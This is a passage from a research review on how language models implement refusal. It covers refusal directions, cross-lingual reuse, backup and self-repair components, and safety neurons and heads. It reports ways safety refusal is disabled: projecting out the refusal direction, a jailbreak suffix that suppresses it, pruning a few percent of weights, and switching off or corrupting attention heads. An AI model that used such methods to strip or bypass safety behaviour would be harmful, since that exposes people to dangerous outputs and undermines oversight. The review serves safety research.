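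The direction was not strictly necessary for refusal in every model either. With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B answered 62.9 percent of a standard set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 4.4 percent with its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. The Qwen models, whose default prompt is minimal, behaved about the same with and without that prompt. Written instructions could apparently keep Llama-2 70B mostly harmless without the direction. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that trained and prompted values use partly separate mechanisms.

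Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of general ability, but it consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that Ma and colleagues used to measure honesty. Llama-3 70B's accuracy fell from 61.8 to 59.5 percent. Some of these questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss, so the drop may not reflect a general loss of honesty.

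Arditi and colleagues also examined a jailbreak in Qwen 1.8B, a meaningless string that stops the model from refusing when appended to a harmful request. The string reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. Having several heads contribute did not prevent the failure, because one input disabled all eight together, which is a common-cause failure. The researchers studied only one such string in one model.

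### Whole cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of by averaging activations. They adjusted a random direction until removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also required that removing it leave the answers to harmless requests unchanged.

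The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference-of-means direction, and often better, with smaller side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the difference-of-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the new direction lowered it to 51.4.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for sets of perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N such that every mixture

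r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

also controls refusal. The mixtures form a *cone*. With two directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

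A model can have a cone of refusal directions but only one refusal mechanism. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along a single direction r is high enough. Projecting out a direction whose cosine with r is c leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the activation along r. If b₁ and b₂ lie at 45 degrees on either side of r, c² is 1/2, so removing either one halves this activation, and removing any direction between them reduces it further. If half the usual activation is too weak to trigger refusal, every direction in this cone passes the removal test.

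This explanation works less well for larger cones, because removing one of five perpendicular directions equally close to r leaves 80 percent of the signal. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that different directions from a cone in Gemma 2 2B succeeded on different prompts, which suggests that the directions do not all have exactly the same effect.

### A stricter test than a right angle

Wollschläger and colleagues also found working directions perpendicular to the difference of means. Removing a perpendicular direction leaves the original one unchanged in that layer, but the two can still belong to the same mechanism because later layers can connect them. Suppose an early layer writes a signal of 4 along a direction s, and a later layer writes half of the signal along s onto a perpendicular direction r. The signal along r is normally 2, but it falls to 0 if researchers remove s.

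The researchers observed this kind of influence. When they removed either of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Two directions r and s meet it if, at every layer examined,

cos(x, r) = cos(x without s, r) and cos(x, s) = cos(x without r, s),

where x is the model's activation vector and "x without s" is the vector that results when researchers remove s throughout the network. In other words, removing either direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other, even after all the intervening layers have done their work.

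The researchers searched for directions that met this criterion almost exactly, and found several in each model that affected refusal more than random directions did. Each new direction had to be independent of all the earlier ones, and later directions tended to have less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, each additional direction they removed suppressed more refusals, and removing four or more together suppressed more than removing the difference-of-means direction. They also found strings of text that suppressed the first independent direction and made the model answer 36 percent of harmful requests. Prompts can therefore affect this direction, so it is not just a by-product of editing activations.

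Wollschläger and colleagues take this as proof that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. That may be right, but the mechanisms do not look like backups for each other. The independent directions are constructed so that removing the difference-of-means direction leaves them as strong as before, yet the model still stops refusing many harmful requests when it is removed. The other directions evidently can't sustain those refusals alone. Each direction may instead add a partial contribution to the same decision.

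The criterion is also limited because it measures whether a direction is still present, not whether later layers can use it to produce a refusal. The researchers enforced independence on a particular set of harmful prompts. They also trained all the directions to produce the same target answers, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

### The same direction in many languages

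*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model learns to refuse separately in each language. If so, removing the English refusal direction would leave refusals in Thai intact. For the test, the researchers translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages.

Removing the English refusal direction greatly increased the share of harmful requests that models answered in every language where they had previously refused. Removing directions from German, Chinese or Thai also worked. In three models, removing any one of these raised this share to around 90 percent or more in nearly all the languages. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

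Before the English refusal direction was removed, Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.9 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9 percent in English. Gemma-2-9B answered 57 percent in Yoruba, and removing the English direction raised this to 87 percent. So most of Gemma's refusals in Yoruba depended on the direction it used in English.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) extended the experiment to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The results in Belarusian were much like those in English. Removing the English refusal direction raised the share of harmful requests answered in Belarusian from 25 to 99 percent, and removing the Belarusian direction worked nearly as well on English requests. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model answered about nine in ten harmful requests even before the removal.

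Ivanova concluded that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably control refusal in any language, but this seems too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised the share of harmful requests answered from 25 to 72 percent in Belarusian and from 5 to 33 percent in English, so that direction contained at least part of the shared refusal signal. Directions from both languages would be expected to be unreliable if the model rarely refuses in them, since there would be little refusal activity to compute a direction from.

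Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how strongly harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili activate the English direction. They computed

retained signal = 100 × (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English),

where r_other is the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts in the other language. Most combinations of model and language retained less than 10 percent, and several were negative. Swahili in Llama was the exception at 27 percent. Versions that native speakers had adapted to local culture gave results similar to literal translations, so unfamiliar cultural references do not explain most of the loss.

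Oppong and colleagues regard their results as evidence against a universal representation of harm, although the results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. When a model refuses in another language, it seems to use the same direction as in English, but harmful requests in some languages hardly activate that direction. Training a model to refuse in more languages could fix this weak activation without creating a backup for the shared direction.

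### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six kinds concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that are incomplete, have no determinable answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. The last kind comes from a test of *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

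For each kind of refusal, the researchers computed a direction as the difference between the mean activations on 32 prompts that call for refusal and on 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, pairs of these directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, and the lowest was −0.06, between over-refusal and incomplete requests. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine near zero, so most of these directions are related but clearly distinct. Random variation in the prompts can't explain the differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same kind had average cosines of about 0.96 or more.

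The typical similarity may be partly an artefact of the method. For every kind except over-refusal, Joad and colleagues drew the harmless prompts from the same pool. Suppose a and b are the average activations for two kinds of refusal, c is the average for the harmless prompts, and all three are perpendicular and of length 1 when measured from a common centre. The two refusal directions are then a − c and b − c, and their cosine is

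(a − c) · (b − c) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2.

A cosine of 0.5 could therefore arise even if the two kinds of refusal share nothing except that neither resembles the harmless prompts.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own matched controls. They used 213 sets of four prompts. A set might include a request for a fictional person's phone number, which the model can't know, and one for a real person's private number, which it shouldn't reveal. The other two prompts change a few words to make each request answerable and harmless. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, measured at the layer where they were most similar. The overlap is therefore unlikely to be only an artefact.

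Admitting ignorance expresses honesty, and refusing to reveal private information expresses harmlessness. If both depend on a shared refusal direction, removing it could weaken both. Son and colleagues did not test this, because their behavioural experiments only added directions. They found that a probe trained on safety refusals classified 80 to 86 percent of knowledge cases correctly, while a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63 percent of safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. Knowledge refusals seem to have more signals of their own than safety refusals do.

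### Adding any direction, removing one

The eleven directions in Joad and colleagues' study differ, but adding them had similar effects. The researchers tested each model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and it normally refused half of each group. When steered strongly along any of the eleven directions, Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 percent of the harmless ones. Most directions had a similar effect in Llama and Qwen, though the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed anything in Qwen. Joad and colleagues compare steering to a single knob that makes a model refuse more of everything.

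Part of this similarity is a ceiling effect, since directions can't differ much when nearly all of them produce almost total refusal. With weaker steering, the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused ranged from 38 percent for three of the directions to 82 percent for the unqualified advice direction. The directions could still all control refusal through one shared mechanism, with some affecting it more strongly than others.

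The directions differed more in the reasons models gave for refusing. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all 25 of its sampled refusals cited its limitations, even though the requests were harmful. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, one steered model answered that it had no body. Steering Llama and Qwen along the same direction produced refusals that more often cited safety.

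Joad and colleagues then removed a single direction derived from safety refusals. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model still refused, out of 47 of each kind.

| Kind of refusal | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Unqualified advice | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| General safety | 11 | 15 | 2 |
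| Safety concerns, from a second dataset | 15 | 43 | 17 |
| Over-refusal test | 4 | 30 | 6 |
| Treating the model as a person | 45 | 40 | 47 |
| Incomplete requests | 34 | 11 | 15 |
| No determinable answer | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Abilities the model lacks | 45 | 38 | 28 |

Gemma's results are the easiest to interpret because the researchers chose prompts that it had originally refused. Without the safety direction, it refused hardly any requests about crime or hate speech, but still refused 34 to 45 percent of requests of the four kinds unrelated to safety. Llama's and Qwen's results are mostly similar, but because these models may not have refused all of the prompts to begin with, their figures don't show how much removing the direction changed their behavior.

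In a separate test on Gemma, removing any one of the eleven directions ended at most 14 percent of refusals, even though adding any of them could make the model refuse nearly everything. A possible explanation is that removing a direction leaves 1 − c² of the important signal, where c is the direction's cosine with the one that matters. If the cosine is 0.5, 75 percent of the signal remains. Adding the same direction pushes the model along the important one at half strength, and the researcher can compensate by pushing twice as hard.

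In the same test, removing one direction computed from general harmful requests ended 96 percent of Gemma's safety refusals but only 25 percent of its other refusals. Removing another direction from the same dataset ended only 2 percent of all refusals, so the result depends heavily on which examples researchers use. If a model still refuses after researchers remove a direction, that is therefore weak evidence that it has a backup mechanism for refusal.

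Gemma has measurably different directions for refusing hate speech, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice, but they do not act as backups for one another. When researchers remove one suitable direction, nearly all refusals of all three kinds fail, because the refusals all depend on a shared part.

This holds even though other kinds of refusal partly survive. When a model still says it can't hear a recording, it has kept a different behaviour, one that does not stop it from helping with a crime.

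### The shared core of refusal features

To find out what the directions share, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Gemma and Llama. For each kind of refusal, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered. Steering with the average direction of the top ten features again increased refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, while steering with random features had much weaker effects.

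They then compared the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each kind of refusal in Gemma. Any two lists from the same layer shared between 731 and 977 features, whereas two random lists would share about 61. The researchers describe a core of shared features and a smaller set that appears in only a few kinds of refusal. Some of these specialised features responded to requests for threatening messages, and others to requests for exact predictions of the future.

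The true core may be smaller than these overlaps suggest. At most positions, nearly all features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive. If fewer than 1,000 features favour refusal, the rest of each list is filled with features that don't really differ between the two groups, and a consistent rule for breaking ties could put the same ones in every list. The steering experiment is better evidence for a shared mechanism because it used only ten features at a time.

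The features' labels are also uncertain. A language model wrote them after reading the prompts that activated each feature most. It labelled one feature "Missing-input/external-content requests" when given prompts from all the datasets, but "Malware and doxxing requests" when given only prompts about crime. The feature may respond to something common to both kinds of request that neither label describes.

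*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found an even narrower bottleneck. It breaks a small model's refusal direction into features and reports that only one carries the causal effect. This feature promotes the word that opens a refusal, such as "As" in English or its Chinese equivalent. The same search through 32,768 features found no similar marker for wrong answers. So a model can have a clear internal signal for declining to answer without a comparable one for making something up, even though both matter for honesty.

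There is some evidence of backup features. Joad and colleagues report that *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found "hydra" features, which remain dormant until researchers suppress earlier refusal features. But removing the safety direction from Gemma ended nearly all of its refusals of harmful requests, which suggests that either such features can't fully take over in Gemma or the removal disabled them too.

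### What a model keeps after it stops refusing

Removing the refusal direction does not necessarily remove the model's ability to recognise harm. *Minionese* (2026) describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the activations still represented the request as harmful. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. Harm detection was strongest in the middle layers and shared across languages, but the change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the direction for harm, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer.

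Harm detection and refusal are therefore successive stages, and neither can substitute for the other. An attacker can stop the model from refusing either by preventing the first stage from detecting the harm or by disabling the second.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, looked for a link between refusal and moral judgement. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate on the test prompts from 25 percent to zero but changed the moral judgement score by only 0.02. The moral representation formed during pretraining, and later training rotated it by about 40 degrees but otherwise left it largely intact. The refusal direction, by contrast, was mostly new after safety training, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its closest earlier counterpart.

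To see what information refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the moral representation between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Swapping larger parts affected moral judgement more and more, but the effect on refusal soon levelled off at about what a single harm direction could produce. About three quarters of what determined refusal lay outside the moral representation.

This detailed result comes from one model. In a simpler comparison, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals seemed to depend on broad moral information, and the results for Qwen2.5-7B were inconclusive. But for a model like OLMo-3, a test of moral judgement would be a poor check on safety, because the model could still pass after losing the ability to refuse.

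## Evidence from damaging components: whether other parts take over

Researchers can switch off a single layer, attention head or neuron and let the rest of the network adjust, rather than removing a direction from the whole network. If the behaviour persists, either another part took over or the component never mattered much. Researchers compare two measures of what the component does to distinguish these cases.

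### Direct and total effects

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and turns the scores into probabilities. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much it adds to the score of a given token. This is its *direct effect*:

direct effect = (u · c) / s,

where c is the component's output, u is the vector that the network's output stage uses to score the token, and s is a factor that rescales the stream before scoring. The *total effect* is how far the score falls when researchers ablate the component and let every later layer react.

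In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating a layer of Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, had a smaller total effect than direct effect for most layers and sentences. They gave the model 1,209 unfinished factual sentences, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner plays, and replaced each layer's output with its output from other sentences. The total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

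Suppose a layer directly adds 2 points to the score for "baseball", but the score falls by only 0.6 when researchers ablate the layer. Later layers must have made up the other 1.4 points, or 70 percent of the layer's contribution. Self-repair is usually measured as this gap between the direct effect (2 points) and the total effect (0.6 points).

McGrath and colleagues also found roughly seventy percent repair in the middle layers, where repair was strongest. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which looks like a backup taking over. They called this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers also helped, but they seem less like backups, because they normally lower the score of the leading token and lowered it less after the ablation.

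DeepMind trained this model without *dropout*, which might otherwise have explained such backups. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the damage.

### Partial and noisy repair

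Ablating whole layers of one model on one kind of sentence is a narrow test. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text like their training data. Later layers still offset part of the damage, but the amount varied greatly between heads and between tokens. Sometimes the repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so removing a useful head improved the prediction.

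Part of the repair came from rescaling. Before scoring tokens, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the stream, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the removal enlarges what remains by 2 percent. The new score is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but warn that this figure is only a rough guide.

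Another part of the apparent repair came from a few neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write. If a head adds x to a token's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x and the other 0.7x looks like repair. Different neurons did this on different tokens. For one head, no neuron was among the ten with the strongest repair effect on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

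Rushing and Nanda also discuss how real backups could arise. Several heads might be able to do the same job, and the first to do it might leave a signal that the job is done. Removing that head would also remove the signal, so a later head would do the job instead. Rushing and Nanda found some evidence for this, but some basic kinds of head do not seem to have such substitutes.

### Three heads and their eight backups

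The clearest example of backup heads comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Researchers traced this prediction to three heads that copy the right name to the output, and found eight others that do more of the copying when those three are removed.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the model's margin, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. Removing the three main heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the main heads but froze the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response was supporting the behaviour. A test of functional redundancy needs to remove the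 main heads and the backups together, and doing so did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues also proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component to anyone who measures components one at a time in the undamaged model. Their solution is to remove the main heads first, then score every other head u by

growth = (effect of removing u without the main heads) − (effect of removing u with them).

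If researchers pick one known backup and one other head at random, this score ranks the backup higher 94 percent of the time. The best comparable method that used only the undamaged model did so 67 percent of the time. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss caused similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

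The method requires researchers to already know the main components, and it is less convincing outside this example. The growth score agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests across four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Copying a name is also a much simpler behaviour than honesty or harmlessness.

### A fixed rule that looks like repair

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that each component that seems to take over is following a fixed rule that also operates in the undamaged model, rather than reacting to damage.

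They tested this on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B by asking whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in one detail. In every model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a range of values and measured how much each later unit then contributed to the correct answer. A unit here is a neuron or a similar direction taken from the weights. The contribution roughly followed

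E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is how much of the core's signal remains. At λ = 1 the core neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it is halfway between its values on the two partners, so it carries no information about which is true. At λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the other partner. The constant γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core, and "own" is what it contributes when the core's signal is absent.

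A hypothetical unit with own = 1 and γ = −1.5 contributes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 when the core is intact, which works against the correct answer. When the core's signal is removed, the unit contributes +1.0, which supports the correct answer. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, so its apparent compensation does not involve a backup mechanism switching on.

An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish this unit from a true emergency backup, because the contribution of both would go from −0.5 to +1.0. Setting λ to an intermediate value such as 0.5 can distinguish them, because the rule gives a contribution of 0.25, whereas a unit that switched on at some threshold would still be at −0.5 or already at 1.0.

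Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 units that the core neurons could influence, and 68 of them responded reliably. Of these, 52 were *counterweights*, with a negative γ like the invented unit, and 16 were *relays*, which pass on the core's signal. The researchers fitted each line to measurements at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at λ = 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance in the test measurements, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9 percent of a unit's range. This is good evidence against sudden switching in these units, though other smooth curves might fit as well as a straight line.

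The slopes also seem to reflect how the network is wired. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core neuron's output tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. But this alignment can't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates with the unit's ordinary contribution about as well as with its slope.

If the rule is right, many ablation experiments have removed more than their designers intended. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 3, and each unit of λ corresponds to a change of 1, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −3. This goes far beyond removing the signal, since it pushes the neuron three times as far from the midpoint as the false statement does. Counterweights would then respond much more than to a clean removal, although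 their response levels off when λ is outside the range from −1 to 1.

The main limitation is that the experiment covers one task and one position in the text, where the model answers with a single word. The researchers also chose units that promote or suppress words related to truth, so other parts of the network could have a different mix of counterweights and relays. They leave open whether the rule holds for longer answers, such as refusals.

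### Whether a counterweight is a backup

A counterweight provides redundancy only if it is useful once the main signal is gone. This depends on "own" in the equation, not on γ. Suppose the core neuron adds 3 points to the correct answer and two counterweights both have γ = −1.5.

| | Signal intact | Signal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Core neuron | 3 | 0 |
| Counterweight with own = 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1 |
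| Counterweight with own = 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0 |

In both cases the neuron's direct effect is 3 and the total falls by 1.5, so the standard measure gives 1.5 points of self-repair. But the model with own = 1 still scores the correct answer higher, while the model with own = 0 no longer does. A model can therefore show a lot of self-repair and have no backup. Researchers need to check the total that remains after the ablation as well as how much less it fell than expected.

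When Ahmad and colleagues completely reversed the core's signal in the four models, the average margin in favour of the correct answer kept 43 to 47 percent of its normal size. Other parts of the network must therefore carry enough information to outweigh the misleading core neurons on average. The verdict is functionally redundant relative to those neurons, whether or not any unit changes its behaviour in response to the damage.

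The same reasoning narrows the disagreement about GPT-2's backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test on the name-copying task followed their rule, all with negative slopes, and concluded that the reported backup was a coupling already active in the undamaged model. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, but they measured those heads contributing 0.57 before any damage and more as each main head was removed. If removing the main heads roughly corresponds to λ = 0, these figures give own = 1.68 and γ = −1.11, though the numbers are only illustrative because the two groups measured contributions differently. A set of heads can follow a fixed rule and still be a real backup, because it supports the right answer when the main heads are gone.

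### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Language models can also correct for a disturbance through the text they write. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards the topic of body positions. The model began to describe standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to probability, although the steering was still on.

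Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4 percent of steered answers and improved its answer in 3.8 percent. The four smaller models improved their answers in less than 1 percent. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 answers without steering.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find 26 features in Llama-3.3-70B whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and answers that did not. When they set all 26 to zero, the share of answers with a restart fell from 7.4 to 5.5 percent. Removing random features of similar strength did not reduce successful recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarting, but about three quarters of the restarts did not depend on them.

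A model can restart its answer just because it reads its own off-topic text, so a restart does not necessarily mean that it detected the interference in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of off-topic answers into a fresh conversation without steering. The model restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of these cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent of the matching steered answers. About 95 percent of its corrections succeeded without steering, compared with half under steering.

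That explains less of what happens afterwards. The steered model's text scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text to continue, 30.4 when it continued a relevant passage of matching length, and 54.5 after the model had corrected itself. Having relevant text to build on therefore explains roughly half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may provide especially useful context, or the correction may activate other mechanisms.

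The experiment shows that an effect on the first few words can be a poor measure of an effect on the whole answer. However, it concerned staying on topic, which is not a value in the sense used here, and did not involve steering towards harmful content. If a similar process operates for harmful content, it might help a model resist an attacker, but it could also undo steering that developers use to make the model safer.

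### Small sets of safety neurons

Researchers studying refusal have mostly tested which components are necessary, without measuring how the others respond. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models mattered for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks. They deleted weights that mattered for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. Deleting about 3 percent of a model's weights this way could raise the attack success rate from zero to over 90 percent, with little loss of general ability.

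The remaining 97 percent of the weights evidently couldn't restore refusal, but some of them may still take part in it. The model must understand a request for help with fraud before it can refuse, and Wei and colleagues deliberately left out weights that it also needs for other tasks, because they wanted a small set that they could delete without general damage. Choosing attention heads by the accuracy of their probes worked less well, which is another reason to doubt that the parts where a value is easiest to read are the ones that produce it.

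In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024; final version at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, titled *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*), Chen, Wang and colleagues copied activations from a model with safety training into one without it, rather than disabling neurons in a safe model. They selected the 20,000 neurons whose activations differed most between the two models, 3 to 6 percent of the total. Copying these neurons' activations recovered over 90 percent of the safe model's performance on the main test, while copying those of the same number of random neurons had no effect.

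This shows that the chosen neurons are enough to make an unsafe model behave much more safely, but a safe model might still refuse without them because other neurons could compensate. Recovery was also less complete on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where the patched models closed 71 to 82 percent of the gap in safety scores. The training method made it more likely that the effect would be found in neurons, because safety training could only rescale activations in the MLP layers, not change the attention heads.

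Chen and colleagues found about 15,000 neurons that were among the most affected by both safety training and helpfulness training. Copying the activations of these neurons from a helpful model into a safe one made the safe model more helpful but less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. Damage to these neurons could therefore affect both safety and helpfulness, even if the two depend on different patterns of activity.

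Other estimates of the share of safety neurons are smaller. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, put it below 1 percent. *Who Transfers Safety?* describes a very small set that regulates refusal across several languages, which fits the earlier finding that models reuse one refusal direction in many languages. The percentages are not directly comparable because one study counts individual weights, the others count neurons, and each uses its own rule for what to include.

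### Conflicting results on attention heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked attention heads by how much they write along the refusal direction. Switching off the highest-ranked heads for each harmful prompt made harmful answers more common in all four models they tested. Llama-3, for example, gave detailed instructions for poisoning food after losing 50 of its 1,024 heads. The highest-ranked heads were largely the same across prompts.

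Removing more heads eventually caused general damage, and with 200 removed, answers became very short or incoherent. One Qwen model replied that it did not understand the question in 4 percent of answers with 100 heads removed and 46 percent with 200. A judge that looks only for harmful content would count such replies as safe, so Huang and colleagues warn against taking them as a sign that refusal has recovered.

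By contrast, Srivastava and Panda (2026) found in *Attention Is Where You Attack* that removing the heads they had identified as important for safety barely affected refusal, whereas corrupting what such heads attend to made two of three models answer about a third of harmful requests. They conclude that the rest of the network can compensate when a head is missing but cannot detect when a head's output is misleading.

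That may be right, but a simpler explanation doesn't require other parts to compensate. Suppose 40 heads each write 0.25 along the refusal direction, for a total of 10, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 6.

| Change to the heads | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Refuses |
| Remove 10 heads | 7.5 | Refuses |
| Remove 20 heads | 5 | Complies |
| Make 10 heads write −0.25 instead | 5 | Complies |

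No head in this example changes in response to another. The model still works without ten heads because it had more signal than it needed. It fails when the same ten heads write the opposite signal because reversing a head reduces the total signal twice as much as removing it. In the dose experiment's terms, removing a head corresponds to λ = 0 and reversing it to λ = −1.

The example can also reconcile the two studies of heads. Huang and colleagues chose heads by their contribution to the refusal direction, removed more of them, and adjusted the choice to each prompt. Srivastava and Panda used a different criterion, so the heads they removed may have contributed less to the total. Ma and colleagues chose heads by the accuracy of their probes, and masking 15 percent of heads also gave weak results for harmlessness.

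### Which components can sustain refusal

Removing a whole head also removes anything else it does. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, avoided this by projecting the refusal direction out of the output of selected components only. Each component was all of a layer's attention or all of its MLP. They started with every component before the layer where removing the direction works best, then dropped components from the list as long as editing the remaining ones still stopped the model from refusing.

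| Model | Components in the final set | Share of the full effect | Attack success when editing only the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 27 | 88% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 11 of 29 | 97% | 3.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 10 of 35 | 101% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 91% | 34.6% |

When the researchers edited the set of 13 components in Gemma, the other 14 could still write along the refusal direction. But the model stopped refusing almost as often as when the researchers removed the direction from the stream, so the other components evidently did not take over. The final sets still contain ten or more large components, so refusal is localised only by comparison with the whole network. Several slightly different sets worked about equally well, though they shared a core of 8 to 12 components.

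In Mistral and Qwen, editing the components outside the main set also had some effect, so Siu and colleagues suggest that these models encode refusal more redundantly. The effect shows that the signal is more widely distributed in these models, but it is evidence against redundancy in the sense of having a backup. If the main set could sustain refusal alone, editing the other components would do nothing. In Qwen, editing them led to harmful answers to about a third of requests, so the model apparently needs both groups of components to refuse those requests.

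They also kept the largest entries of the refusal direction until these made up 95 percent of its squared length, which took 51 to 54 percent of the entries. They report this as the signal being concentrated in about half of the residual stream's dimensions, but a direction with random, normally distributed entries would be almost as concentrated, needing about 55 percent.

### Components that work against refusal

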